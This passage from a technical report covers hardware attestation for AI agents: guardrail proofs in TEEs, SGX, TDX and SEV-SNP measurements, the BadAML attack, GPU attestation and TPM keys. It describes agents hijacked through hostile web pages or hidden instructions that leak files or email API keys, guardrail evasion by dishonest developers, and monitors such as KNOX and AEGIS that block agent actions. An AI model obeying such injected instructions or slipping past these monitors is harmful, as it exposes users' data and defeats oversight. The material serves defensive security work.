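3. For each response, the wrapper hashes the user's message together with the response. The TEE signs a document containing this hash and the wrapper's measurement.
4. The user works out the expected measurement from the public source code, then checks the measurement, the hash and the signature.

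A valid signature proves that this wrapper produced this response to this message. Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw agents in AWS Nitro Enclaves. These TEEs rely on Amazon's hypervisor, so users have to trust Amazon. Verification correctly failed every time they altered the guardrail's code, the signed document or the response.

Responses and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer inside the TEE than outside it, although these figures are rough because times varied so much between requests. Producing the signed document added about 100 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour ($0.192 against $0.0104), mainly because the enclave has to hold the entire guardrail system in memory, which requires a larger machine.

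Jin and colleagues warn against treating the proof as evidence of safety. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can look for ways around it and then serve misleading answers with valid proofs, such as false advice from a financial news agent. The guardrail also makes mistakes when no one is trying to evade it. In their tests, the safety filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content.

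The private agent could also exploit a flaw in the wrapper, for instance by running commands inside the enclave that bypass the guardrail. One suggested defense is to let developers supply only prompts, not executable code. The prototype had another gap. It got safety verdicts from Llama Guard through an outside service, so the signature covered the code that called the model but not the model itself.

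### What happens after loading

After the kernel measures a file, IMA doesn't detect changes to the copy in memory. If an attacker exploits a bug in the agent runtime and takes over the process, PCR 10 can keep its approved value. The run-time registers in Intel TDX have the same limit, since they change only when software adds a measurement.

An attacker can also mislead the agent with a hostile web page, because the agent's next step depends on what it has just read. This requires no bug and changes no measured file. Kurtz and Krawiecka contrast agents with fixed, deterministic programs, whose behavior a verifier can infer from the attested code.

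IMA might record some of the consequences. If the hostile page gets the agent to download and run a new program, the program's hash will appear in the log. But if the agent misuses Git, which it already ran an hour earlier, IMA normally won't add a new entry for Git, because it doesn't measure the same contents twice.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent misled in this way a "hijacked authorized agent" and points out that such an agent can send files out through the encrypted connection to its model provider.

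### Tying actions to the evidence

A trustworthy record of the agent's actions would let someone find such misuse afterwards. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists tying each log entry to an attested environment as a gap, and several projects have tried to fill it.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) uses an ordinary TPM quote. The software combines a hash of the action's outcome with the verifier's nonce, and the TPM signs the result as part of the quote. In a small experiment, the verifier accepted a good record and rejected an old quote, a changed model measurement and a forged outcome. The experiment used an emulated TPM and a placeholder instead of a real model's hash.

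This method prevents anyone from later substituting a different outcome under the same quote. It doesn't show that the outcome was true when the software submitted it, so a compromised runtime could submit a false one. The record is more reliable if a separate program writes it.

In Omega's design, a component that the agent can't alter checks each tool call against a policy, logs the decision and returns the relevant part of the log with the answer. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to email API keys to a stranger, the call fails because the address isn't on the approved list. But the prototype that Bodea and colleagues tested didn't yet include the hardware separation between the agent and this component.

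*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) sets tighter limits for each task. Before the agent acts, the system turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls and permitted system calls (requests to the kernel). A monitor inside a TDX virtual machine blocks anything else and adds every action and verdict to an attested record, with less than 1% overhead. This works best when the task can be planned in advance. An agent that has to change its plan after reading a file will need a new list or a looser one.

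AEGIS, a system by Li and colleagues, instead monitors the agent's system calls from the kernel and compares them with the files, tools, network addresses and data volumes that the agent's task allows. It can slow down or stop an agent that breaks these rules. In an ablation test, the rules alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100%, though this may not carry over to new attacks. AEGIS also assumes that the attacker doesn't start with administrator access to the machines. Measured boot and IMA could show that the approved monitoring program had started, but a hijacked agent that leaked data slowly, within its permitted limits, could still go unnoticed.

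## Computing the measurement of an SGX enclave

A verifier that relies on IMA has to trust the kernel, because the kernel does the hashing. With Intel's SGX, the processor does the hashing and measures only the enclave. Costan and Devadas explain in *Intel SGX Explained* that a TPM's original attestations covered all the software on a computer, while an enclave is meant to hold only some private data and the code that works on it. An agent's developer might use an enclave just for the component that holds the agent's signing key and decides what to sign.

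The operating system loads the enclave, even though SGX treats the operating system as untrusted. It uses the processor to copy pages into protected memory, and the processor hashes the pages as it copies them. If a malicious operating system loads a different program, the hash will be different, and the customer can refuse to send the enclave any secrets. The operating system can also read everything it loads, so a developer can't safely ship an API key inside the enclave file, and the key has to arrive after attestation.

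The finished hash is called MRENCLAVE. It is a single SHA-256 hash of how the enclave was built, page by page.

### From ECREATE to EINIT

SGX memory comes in pages of 4,096 bytes. Four processor operations build an enclave:

1. ECREATE starts the hash and adds a 64-byte record containing the enclave's size.
2. EADD copies in one page and adds a 64-byte record of the page's position, type and permissions.
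3. EEXTEND adds a 64-byte record of the position of one 256-byte chunk, followed by the chunk itself. A whole page takes 16 of these.
4. EINIT closes the hash, checks the developer's signature and lets the enclave run. EEXTEND no longer works after this.

Anyone who has the enclave file and knows the loading order can repeat the calculation without an SGX processor. Intel's test code for the Linux kernel does so, and it lays out the records like this:

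| Record | First 8 bytes | Next fields | Zeros at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECREATE | The text "ECREATE" | Size of the frame where the processor saves its registers during an interruption (4 bytes); enclave size, a power of two (8 bytes) | 44 bytes |
| EADD | The text "EADD" | Page offset (8 bytes); page type and permissions (8 bytes) | 40 bytes |
| EEXTEND | The text "EEXTEND" | Chunk offset (8 bytes) | 48 bytes |

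If the loader measures each page straight after adding it, the calculation is:

**MRENCLAVE = SHA-256(C ‖ A₁ ‖ E₁,₁ ‖ D₁,₁ ‖ … ‖ E₁,₁₆ ‖ D₁,₁₆ ‖ A₂ ‖ …)**

C is the ECREATE record and A₁ is the EADD record for page 1. E₁,₁ is the EEXTEND record for that page's first chunk, and D₁,₁ is the chunk's contents. Exactly 256 bytes of contents follow every EEXTEND record, so nobody can disguise a record as page contents or page contents as a record.

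For a 1 MiB enclave with every page fully measured, the byte counts are:

- One chunk: 64 + 256 = 320 bytes
- One page: 64 + 16 × 320 = 5,184 bytes
- 256 pages: 256 × 5,184 = 1,327,104 bytes
- With the ECREATE record: 1,327,104 + 64 = 1,327,168 bytes

The records therefore add about 27% to the enclave's 1,048,576 bytes of contents. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, and this enclave's input fills 20,737 of them. The processor counts the blocks because SHA-256 hashes in the total length at the end.

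MRENCLAVE has no event log, so if the value is wrong, the verifier learns that something in the build differed, but not which page.

### What changes the result

Take a 16 KiB enclave with two measured pages. A code page at offset 0 is readable and executable, and a data page at offset 4,096 is readable and writable. The hash input is 64 + 2 × 5,184 = 10,432 bytes long. Here is how some changes to the build affect it:

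| Change | Effect on the hash input |
|---|---|
| Move the data page to offset 8,192 | New offsets in one EADD record and 16 EEXTEND records |
| Make the data page executable | One different bit in an EADD record |
| Add the data page before the code page | The same records and contents, but the two 5,184-byte runs swap places |
| Load the whole enclave at another address in the process | None, because offsets count from the start of the enclave |

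The first three changes alter the input, so they produce a new MRENCLAVE. Moving a page matters because code that reads a fixed offset would find something else there. Permissions matter because an attacker who can write to an executable page can add code to the enclave. The Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* explains that the processor enforces these permissions separately from the kernel's page tables. The kernel therefore can't later make a read-only page writable.

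Reordering the loading steps leaves the enclave with exactly the same memory and makes it no less safe. The hash changes only because SHA-256 reads its input in sequence. A developer who publishes a reference value therefore has to fix the loading order along with the code. A loader that added every page first and measured them all afterwards would also get a different value.

Build tools can also get a record wrong for pages that define where a thread may enter the enclave. The processor silently sets these pages' permissions to zero, so a tool that hashes any other permissions will compute a different measurement from the processor's. Linux therefore rejects requests to add such a page with nonzero permissions.

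None of the records includes the enclave's debug setting, so MRENCLAVE is the same with debugging on or off. In debug mode, the host can read the enclave's memory. The attestation evidence includes the mode separately, and a verifier has to check it.

### Pages whose contents nobody measured

EADD and EEXTEND are separate operations, so the loader can add a page with EADD and never call EEXTEND on it. MRENCLAVE then records the page's offset and permissions but not its contents, so the host can fill the page with anything and still get the approved hash.

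Leaving the contents of empty pages unmeasured saves time when an enclave needs working memory. For 1 GiB of these pages, the EADD records add about 17 MB to the hash input, and measuring the contents would add another 1.34 GB. Skipping this measurement is safe if the enclave's code overwrites each page before reading it.

An unmeasured page is dangerous if the enclave's code relies on its initial contents. Suppose an agent's signing component keeps its list of permitted websites on an unmeasured page. The host can add its own site to the list, and the verifier won't detect the change. An unmeasured executable page is worse, because the host can put code on it, and that code will have access to every secret in the enclave if anything jumps to it.

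The hash alone gives no hint that such pages exist. A reviewer needs the enclave file and the loader's settings, and can then work as follows:

1. List every page in loading order, with its offset, type and permissions, and note which chunks the loader measures.
2. Recompute the hash from this list and compare it with MRENCLAVE. If the list wrongly shows a page as measured, the two won't match.
3. Pick out every page with fewer than 16 EEXTEND operations. Linux offers a choice between measuring a page and not measuring it, but the processor itself would accept a page with only some chunks measured.
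4. Check that none of these pages is executable, and that the code writes to each of them before reading it.

The input's byte count is a useful cross-check, since leaving a page's contents unmeasured shortens the input by 16 × 320 = 5,120 bytes. If 64 of the 256 pages in the 1 MiB enclave were unmeasured working memory, the input would shrink from 1,327,168 bytes to 999,488.

Anything the enclave loads after EINIT is also outside the hash. This includes an agent's Python scripts and model weights if the enclave reads them from disk, and any pages it accepts while running, which newer versions of SGX allow. To cover the scripts and weights, the measured code can contain their expected hashes and refuse to use any file that doesn't match.

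### MRSIGNER and the signed structure

Every enclave comes with a signed structure called SIGSTRUCT. It contains the MRENCLAVE value the developer expects, the enclave's required attributes, a product ID and a security version number. The developer signs these with a 3,072-bit RSA key and includes the public key in the structure.

At EINIT, the processor checks the signature and compares the expected MRENCLAVE with the one it has just computed. If either check fails, the enclave doesn't start. Otherwise, the processor stores the SHA-256 hash of the signer's public key as a second identity, MRSIGNER.

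Checking the signature s against the public modulus m means computing s³ mod m, which would normally require dividing very long numbers. SIGSTRUCT spares the processor this work by supplying the two quotients in advance:

**q₁ = ⌊s² / m⌋, r = s² − q₁m**

**q₂ = ⌊s·r / m⌋, s³ mod m = s·r − q₂m**

The processor then needs only multiplication and subtraction.

Anyone can generate an RSA key, so a valid signature doesn't mean that anyone trustworthy approved the enclave. SGX originally had launch control, under which the computer's owner needed Intel's approval for each enclave. Costan and Devadas called this perhaps their most troubling finding, since it could let Intel choose which companies succeed in industries that depend on cloud computing. Later processors let the computer's software choose which signing key to accept. Linux supports only this arrangement, and before each EINIT it sets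 the accepted key to whichever one signed the enclave. An attacker's enclave will therefore start as readily as anyone else's, and the remote verifier must decide which MRSIGNER values to accept.

The signer's key isn't part of MRENCLAVE, so an enclave signed by two people has one MRENCLAVE and two possible MRSIGNER values. Each signer chooses the product ID and version number freely, so an attacker could take an old enclave with a known flaw and sign it again as version 99. A verifier should rely on those numbers only after checking MRSIGNER.

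### Trusting the hash or the signer

A verifier can approve an enclave by its exact MRENCLAVE or by its signer. *Enclave Operation*, a chapter of Intel's processor manual, presents the signer as a way to avoid maintaining a list of hashes. The two policies differ most when something changes:

| Event | Policy: exact MRENCLAVE | Policy: MRSIGNER, product ID and minimum version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update | Every verifier needs the new hash before the rollout, and the old one until it ends | Nothing to do |
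| Security fix | Add the new hash and remove the old one | The signer raises the version number, and verifiers raise their minimum |
| The signer releases a malicious build | Verifiers reject it | Verifiers accept it |
| A thief steals the signing key | No effect on which code verifiers accept | Verifiers accept the thief's enclaves until they stop trusting the key |

The exact hash is the better choice when the customer doesn't want to trust the developer, or when someone has audited one particular build. The first case applies to users of Proof-of-Guardrail, because the developer might cheat. The exact hash also suits small components that rarely change, such as one that only holds a key and signs requests.

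An outsider can connect the MRENCLAVE hash to published source code only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same bytes. Otherwise, a different compiler version can change the hash. The Fedora Project's notes on packaging SGX indicate that Intel uses a reproducible build environment for the enclaves it supplies as part of SGX.

Trusting the signer makes more sense than checking the exact hash when one company both writes the agent and runs the verifier, or when releases are frequent. An agent runtime with weekly releases would produce 52 hashes a year, and a verifier missing one of them would reject legitimate agents. Tying stored data to the exact hash also makes updates harder, because the next build can't get a key that SGX derived from the previous build's MRENCLAVE.

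A signer policy needs all three values. If the verifier checks only MRSIGNER, it will accept any enclave the company has ever signed with that key, including an unrelated test program or a release with a known vulnerability. The minimum version helps only if the developer raises the version number with each security fix. If a fix is released under the old number, the verifier can't tell the repaired enclave from the vulnerable one without checking MRENCLAVE.

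Both policies assume the evidence came from a genuine processor whose attestation key is still secret. Physical attacks with an interposer threaten that assumption, and Intel reaffirms in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice that it considers them out of scope.

### The end of SGX

On October 9, 2026, Intel announced that it would phase out SGX and concentrate on TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last with SGX, and Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. Roach (2026) reports in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* that Diamond Rapids isn't due until 2027.

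This reverses Intel's earlier position. When Intel dropped SGX from its PC processors, it described its Xeon server line as "full steam ahead" with the technology, and Intel wrote on a support page that it had no plans to deprecate SGX on Xeon Scalable processors.

The main reason for the change is the work SGX requires of developers. Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* (2026) explains that they have to adapt each application and separate out the code to protect, which is reasonable for a small critical component but awkward across thousands of virtual servers. TDX avoids most of that work, and Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba already offer it in their clouds. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission that AMD made the better choice for hosting companies by protecting whole virtual machines from the start.

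Operators of existing SGX deployments have several years to move off SGX, and a small enclave is still a sensible place for an agent's signing key. New projects have less reason to start with SGX, because a company that buys a Diamond Rapids server in 2028 may get only a few years of SGX security updates.

Intel's transition guide directs developers to TDX and confidential containers, but enclaves cannot be converted automatically. A team that moves its agent's signing component to TDX will add an operating system to the trusted computing base, and its verifiers will have to replace their MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER rules with rules for TDX measurements.

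## Measuring a confidential virtual machine

An enclave can be small enough for one hash to cover all its code, but a confidential virtual machine usually isn't. When the machine starts, its memory may hold only virtual firmware, which does the job of a PC's UEFI firmware. This firmware then loads a kernel, an operating system and an agent from a disk that the host controls. Intel TDX provides one register for the launch measurement and four more for what the machine loads afterwards. AMD SEV-SNP provides only a launch measurement, so the owner has to cover later software some other way.

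### MRTD, Intel's launch measurement

On TDX, the hypervisor chooses what goes into a new virtual machine, but it can't write to the machine's private memory. It has to ask the TDX Module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected processor mode. The module adds the pages and hashes each step with SHA-384 to produce a value called MRTD. Intel describes four operations in the May 2026 edition of its specification:

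1. TDH.MNG.INIT starts the hash.
2. TDH.MEM.PAGE.ADD adds one 4,096-byte page. It puts a 128-byte record into the hash, containing the operation's name and the page's address in the virtual machine.
3. TDH.MR.EXTEND adds a similar record for one 256-byte chunk of the page, followed by the chunk itself. A whole page takes 16 of these.
4. TDH.MR.FINALIZE closes the hash. The first two kinds of addition, pages and chunks, no longer work after this.

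A fully measured page therefore contributes 128 + 16 × (128 + 256) = 6,272 bytes, and a 4 MiB firmware image of 1,024 pages contributes 6,422,528 bytes. As with SGX, the loader can skip measuring the contents of pages that the machine's own code will wipe before use. The loader commonly skips the firmware's stored settings too, so the firmware has to measure them itself once it is running.

MRTD leaves out the structures that the module uses to manage the machine, including one for each virtual processor. A machine with two virtual processors can therefore have the same MRTD as one with eight. This is safe because the module starts every processor at the same fixed address, which the host cannot change.

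The host's settings for the machine aren't in MRTD either. The attestation evidence lists some of them separately, such as whether debugging is on, and a verifier has to check these. The evidence omits others, including, according to Intel, the processor features that the host reports to the guest through the CPUID instruction.

### The run-time registers

After the launch, software inside the virtual machine can extend four run-time measurement registers (RTMRs). They start at zero and follow the same extend rule as a TPM's PCRs, with SHA-384 as the hash function. The host can't extend them. By convention, virtual firmware and Linux use them as follows, though a verifier should check what a particular image does:

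| Register | What usually goes in |
|---|---|
| RTMR 0 | Firmware settings, secure boot keys and the hardware description from the host |
| RTMR 1 | The boot loader and kernel |
| RTMR 2 | The kernel command line and initrd |
| RTMR 3 | Nothing, unless the owner's software uses it |

An event log accompanies the registers, and a verifier replays it as it would a TPM's.

The verifier has to check MRTD before it relies on any of the four runtime measurement registers, because tampered firmware could extend them with false hashes, just as replaced startup code can on a PC. On TDX, though, the tampering would change MRTD, because the TDX Module measures the firmware before it runs.

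Newer versions of the module also support something close to SGX's MRSIGNER. The virtual machine presents a signed structure that specifies which of the five measurements it applies to and assigns a product ID and a security version number. The evidence then includes the signer's identity, so a verifier can apply a signer policy as with SGX. The module supports only one such structure per machine, so the firmware supplier, the Linux distributor and the agent's developer can't each sign their own layer.

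A verifier should also check SERVTD_HASH, which identifies any service virtual machine attached to the agent's machine. The host can attach one without the agent's consent, and doing so doesn't change MRTD. At present the only kind is a migration service, which helps to move a running machine to another server. A verifier that ignored SERVTD_HASH could approve an agent whose memory passes through a migration service that nobody has reviewed.

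### AMD's launch digest

On SEV-SNP, a small security processor on the AMD chip measures the virtual machine. Its launch digest starts as 48 zero bytes. For each page that the hypervisor adds, the security processor builds a 112-byte record and replaces the digest with the record's SHA-384 hash:

**new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ page hash ‖ page details ‖ address)**

The old digest and the page hash take 48 bytes each, the details, which include the page's type and permissions, take 8, and the address takes the last 8. The order of the pages matters both in AMD's digest, which is a chain of short hashes, and in MRTD, which is a single long hash.

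Every page gets a record, but only two of the six page types have their contents hashed. For the other four, the page hash field holds zeros.

| Page type | Contents hashed? | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Firmware code and data |
| Processor state | Yes | The starting registers of one virtual processor |
| Zero | No | Zeros, which the security processor writes itself |
| Unmeasured | No | Anything the host chooses |
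| Secrets | No | Keys that the security processor writes for the guest |
| CPUID | No | Processor features, which the security processor checks |

SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor set a virtual processor's starting registers, including the address of its first instruction. If the digest left these registers out, a malicious host could start approved code in the middle and skip a security check. The digest therefore covers a page of starting registers for each virtual processor. As a result, a machine with four virtual processors and a machine with eight have different digests even when all their software is the same.

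The starting registers can also include a code for the processor model. An owner who offers an agent in four machine sizes on two generations of AMD processor may need eight reference values for one firmware image. Tools can calculate these values in advance if the owner knows the exact configuration the cloud will use.

AMD's hardware has no equivalent of the run-time registers. One common solution is to put hashes of the kernel, initrd and command line into a page of the firmware before launch. The digest covers that page, and the firmware won't start anything that doesn't match the hashes. The other is a virtual TPM, software that gives a virtual machine the commands and registers of a TPM.

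### Arm realms and Nitro enclaves

Confidential virtual machines in Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) are called realms. The Realm Management Monitor, which is trusted firmware, measures each realm at launch. Each realm has one initial measurement and four registers that it can extend later, as on TDX.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) uses CCA to split an agent on a user's device into separate realms for the agent runtime, the model and third-party applications. Each realm starts from a public image, which the monitor measures. The company that owns the component checks the evidence and only then sends its model weights, prompt or private code over an encrypted connection. The launch measurement therefore identifies the program that receives the private content, but not the content itself.

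The split added less than 5.15% to running time compared with ordinary processes. Abdollahi and colleagues estimated this from a prototype on a hobbyist board, because no CCA hardware was for sale when they published in April 2026.

AWS Nitro Enclaves measure a packaged image that the owner builds from a container. The hypervisor records SHA-384 hashes in registers that AWS also calls PCRs, although their numbering has nothing to do with a PC's:

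- PCR 0 covers the whole image.
- PCR 1 covers the kernel, its command line and the first boot files.
- PCR 2 covers the application.
- PCRs 3 and 4 identify the cloud role and the server instance that started the enclave.
- PCR 8 identifies the certificate that signed the image, if there is one.

In debug mode, the evidence contains zeros instead of the image's measurements, so a verifier that compares these values with real reference values will reject the enclave without needing a separate check for debug mode.

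### Tracing a change

Suppose an owner runs a coding agent in a confidential virtual machine. The firmware starts the Linux kernel directly, and a small launcher then downloads the agent's container. On AMD, the firmware contains the kernel hashes described above. The owner changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | MRTD | Launch digest | The owner doesn't supply it |
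| Kernel | RTMR 1 | Launch digest | PCRs 0 and 1 |
| Kernel command line | RTMR 2 | Launch digest | PCRs 0 and 1 |
| Agent's container | RTMR 3, if the launcher extends it | Nothing | PCRs 0 and 2 |
| Number of virtual processors | RTMR 0, if the firmware measures the hardware description | Launch digest | Nothing |

A service dealing with the agent cares most about the container, which is also the easiest part to leave out of the measurement. On Nitro, the container is part of the image, so the owner can't forget to measure it. On TDX, someone has to write a launcher that hashes the container before starting it. On AMD, the owner could replace the agent without changing the launch digest.

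A more reliable design puts the container in a disk image protected by dm-verity and puts the image's root hash on the kernel command line. Any change to the agent then changes the root hash and therefore the command line, which changes RTMR 2 on Intel and the launch digest on AMD. However, every new release of the agent needs new reference values for the whole machine.

Owners who release often can use a spare field instead. TDX has fields such as MROWNERCONFIG for the owner's configuration, and SEV-SNP has the 32-byte HOST_DATA field. The owner chooses the value, which is the hash of the approved container or of a policy that lists approved containers, and the host supplies it at launch. The hardware includes the value in its evidence but doesn't compare it with anything. The field is useful only if measured code inside the machine reads it and refuses to start a container that doesn't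 match.

### What the launch value covers in each cloud

For most customers, the cloud provider supplies the virtual firmware, so the launch value mainly identifies the provider's code. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the largest providers. Its author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain on TEEs, and focuses mainly on systems that anyone can join, but the technical comparison also applies to agents.

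On Google Cloud, MRTD covers Google's firmware. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the firmware binaries and signs their expected measurements, so a customer can confirm that the machine started the firmware Google intended. But Google doesn't publish the source code, and it builds the firmware with internal tools, so outsiders can't reproduce the build. To find out what the firmware does, a customer would have to reverse engineer the binary.

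Azure runs an extra layer, called a paravisor, inside the confidential virtual machine, between the hypervisor and the customer's operating system. The paravisor lets the machine run operating systems that weren't written for TDX or SEV-SNP. MRTD covers Microsoft's paravisor but not the customer's kernel. The paravisor provides a virtual TPM, whose PCRs record the customer's boot. If the owner in the example above moved to Azure and changed the kernel, MRTD would stay the same and a PCR in the virtual TPM would change.

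A virtual TPM is only as trustworthy as the software that runs it. With an ordinary virtual machine, the host runs the virtual TPM and can make it report anything. Azure's paravisor runs the virtual TPM in memory that the host can't read or alter. To let a verifier confirm that the host hasn't substituted another virtual TPM, the hardware's evidence includes a hash of data containing the virtual TPM's key. The verifier checks Intel's or AMD's signature on the evidence, then checks that the hash matches the data containing the key, and then checks the virtual TPM's own quote and event log.

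Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but customers have no reproducible build to connect the source to the measurement. An auditor can read the code on Azure and obtain the exact binary on Google, but cannot show on either platform that a given source produced the running firmware.

Nitro is much simpler to check because one signed document contains all the PCRs, and its certificate chain leads to AWS. The customer can rebuild the image and calculate its PCRs, but still has to trust AWS's hypervisor, which takes the measurements.

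An owner who doesn't accept these limits can rent a whole server, for instance from OVH, which announced TDX on such servers in 2024. The owner can then compile open-source firmware reproducibly, calculate MRTD and publish both for others to check. This removes the provider's firmware from the trusted computing base, but the evidence still doesn't prove where the server is located.

### BadAML

A virtual machine also needs a description of its hardware, which only the host can provide. The description comes in ACPI tables, a standard format for listing processors, memory and devices. Some of these tables contain small programs in a bytecode called AML, which the guest's kernel runs to set up devices. The tables come from the hypervisor, which the guest isn't supposed to trust, whereas on a PC they come from the manufacturer's firmware.

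*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious host can use these programs to take over a confidential virtual machine. The kernel runs AML with access to all of the machine's memory, including the private pages the host can't reach. A hostile program in an ACPI table can therefore rewrite the kernel or the first files that Linux runs. Memory encryption doesn't stop this, because the access comes from inside the machine. The launch measurement still matches, because the measured firmware and kernel were genuine when loaded.

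The attack worked against both Linux and Windows guests. Takekoshi and colleagues were customers of the clouds they studied and didn't control the hosts, so they loaded the hostile table from inside the guest. In *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, Meyer (2026) ran the attack from the host, on a physical server. Meyer works on Contrast, a product that runs containers in confidential virtual machines, and passed a hostile table to it. The table's program overwrote a test file in the guest's private memory.

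Contrast was vulnerable on AMD but not on Intel. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* explains that on TDX the firmware measures the ACPI tables into RTMR 0, so a malicious table changes the evidence. This helps only a verifier that knows which tables to expect. The hypervisor generates them from the machine's memory size, processors and devices, so each configuration can need its own reference value. Google, for example, doesn't publish signed values for its tables, so a customer there could see that RTMR 0 had changed but not whether the new tables were harmless.

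Turning ACPI off would also stop the attack, but the guest could then fail to find its other processors or its devices. Meyer rejected this for Contrast, and also rejected measuring the ACPI tables because a verifier would have to audit every permitted variation. AMD recommends measuring the tables or cleaning them, but Meyer found that the tools AMD suggests weren't ready for production.

Contrast adopted a remedy that Takekoshi and colleagues had proposed, a sandbox for AML programs. The kernel checks every memory access by an AML program and blocks it if the page is private. Real device setup needs only shared pages, which the host can read and change anyway. Takekoshi and colleagues tested the sandbox on 18 configurations from AWS, Azure, Google and Oracle, with Linux and Windows on both AMD and Intel processors. It blocked the attack without breaking legitimate AML. Each AML memory access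 took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but these accesses are few and mostly happen during boot.

In *ACPI*, a patch sent to the Linux kernel's developers, Foing proposes a similar check for the standard kernel. The check also blocks access when it can't tell whether a page is private. Because the sandbox is part of the kernel, a verifier can tell from the kernel's measurement whether the machine has it. A verifier that accepts only kernels with the sandbox doesn't need to judge the tables.

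### Measuring the GPU

A large model usually runs on a GPU, which has its own memory and firmware. The measurements above cover the virtual machine's software, including the GPU's driver, but not the GPU itself. Nvidia's H100 has to provide separate evidence.

When the GPU starts, its security hardware measures its firmware and settings. The driver in the virtual machine sends a nonce, and the GPU returns its measurements, signed with a private key that Nvidia certified when it made the chip. A verifier checks the certificate and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia. It also has to confirm that the GPU is in confidential mode, in which the GPU blocks the host from accessing GPU memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the virtual machine.

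A verifier needs both results when an agent's model runs on such a GPU. With only the virtual machine's result, it couldn't rule out that the approved software might be sending the model's weights and the user's conversation to a GPU with confidential mode off, or to a fake GPU presented by the host. The GPU's result shows that a genuine H100 is running approved firmware, but not which agent is using it. It doesn't identify the model either, so the virtual machine has to hash the weights before it copies them to the GPU. On TDX, it can record the hash in RTMR 3.

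The two results must also concern the same session, or an operator could present a quote from one server and a GPU report from another. The agent's virtual machine can prevent this by checking the GPU itself and refusing to load the weights if the check fails. A remote verifier can then confirm from the virtual machine's measurements that its software includes this check. A verifier that examines the GPU's report directly can require the virtual machine to include a hash of the report in its own evidence, in the field that TDX and SEV-SNP provide for guest data.

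Verifying a server with eight GPUs means checking eight reports, and an agent that passes work to agents on other servers adds more machines and GPUs to check. Forough and colleagues list attestation across such chains as an open problem. A user who receives the final answer may have evidence about the last machine but none about the others that contributed to the answer.

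## Creating keys in hardware and tying them to measured software

Measurements identify software, but a service also has to recognise the same agent each time it signs in. The agent therefore needs a private key, ideally one that nobody can copy and that works only while approved software is running. TPMs and TEEs create such keys in different ways.

### From a seed to a login key

A TPM contains several large random numbers called seeds, which it never reveals. The endorsement seed identifies the TPM itself, and the storage seed belongs to whoever owns the machine. To get a key from a seed, software sends a template that sets the algorithm, the key's purpose and its restrictions. The TPM then calculates a primary key:

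**primary key = KDF(seed, template)**

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into others. The same seed and template always give the same key, so the TPM can delete a primary key to save space and recalculate it later. Clearing the TPM replaces the storage seed, so the owner loses every key that depended on the old one.

An agent's login key would normally be a child of a storage primary key:

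1. The agent's software asks the TPM for a new key pair. The TPM generates this one at random.
2. The TPM encrypts the private key under its parent and returns the result, which the software saves as an ordinary file.
3. When the agent needs the key, the software loads the file back into the TPM, which decrypts it internally.
4. The software sends the TPM a hash to sign and receives only the signature.

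Malware can copy the encrypted key file, but no other TPM can decrypt it. TPMs can also transfer keys between machines, which is useful for backups. To keep a key on one TPM, the software has to set an attribute called fixedTPM when it creates the key. Nobody can change the attribute afterwards. A TPM can import keys made elsewhere, but it won't mark them as fixed because other copies may exist.

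### Proving which TPM holds the key

A remote service receives only a public key, which malware could have created in software. Proof that a TPM holds the matching private key starts with the manufacturer's certificate for the endorsement key, a primary key derived from the endorsement seed. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the endorsement key doesn't have to stay in the TPM, because the customer can recreate it from the seed and it will still match the certificate.

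An endorsement key is unique to one TPM, so services that all saw it could combine their records and follow a machine around. By default it can only decrypt, and the TPM signs its evidence with separate attestation keys. A certifier, such as the company that runs the agents, vouches for each attestation key after confirming that it sits in the same TPM as the endorsement key:

1. The machine sends the certifier its endorsement certificate and the public part of a new attestation key, which includes the key's attributes.
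2. The certifier checks the certificate, checks that the attributes include fixedTPM, and hashes the public part to get the key's "name".
3. The certifier picks a random value r and a secret challenge. It encrypts r to the endorsement key and encrypts the challenge under KDF(r, name).
4. The TPM recovers r and calculates the name of the attestation key loaded in it. If the name matches, it releases the challenge, and the machine sends this back.
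5. The certifier issues a certificate for the attestation key.

Suppose malware sends a real TPM's endorsement certificate along with a key it made in software. If the malware claims the key is fixed to the TPM, the TPM won't load the private key or release the challenge. If the malware leaves out that claim, the certifier will reject the key at step 2.

The attestation key should also have the "restricted" attribute, which stops it from signing anything that imitates a TPM's own statements. Without it, malware could write a false quote and have the TPM sign it. The agent therefore uses a separate login key for ordinary signatures. The attestation key signs a statement containing the login key's name, so a service can follow the chain from the manufacturer to the endorsement key, the attestation key and the login key.

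This chain shows that the key is in a genuine TPM, but not which computer contains the TPM. A platform certificate from the computer's manufacturer can establish that. The usual challenge also doesn't reveal the TPM's firmware version, so the certifier could approve a key in a TPM with a known flaw.

The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) adds the firmware version to key attestation without requiring extra messages. Instead of a challenge, the certifier sends a temporary key encrypted to the endorsement key. The TPM uses this temporary key to authenticate a statement that includes the attestation key's name and the firmware version. Some newer TPMs also support firmware-limited keys, which become inaccessible when the same TPM runs different firmware, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security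 for connected devices*.

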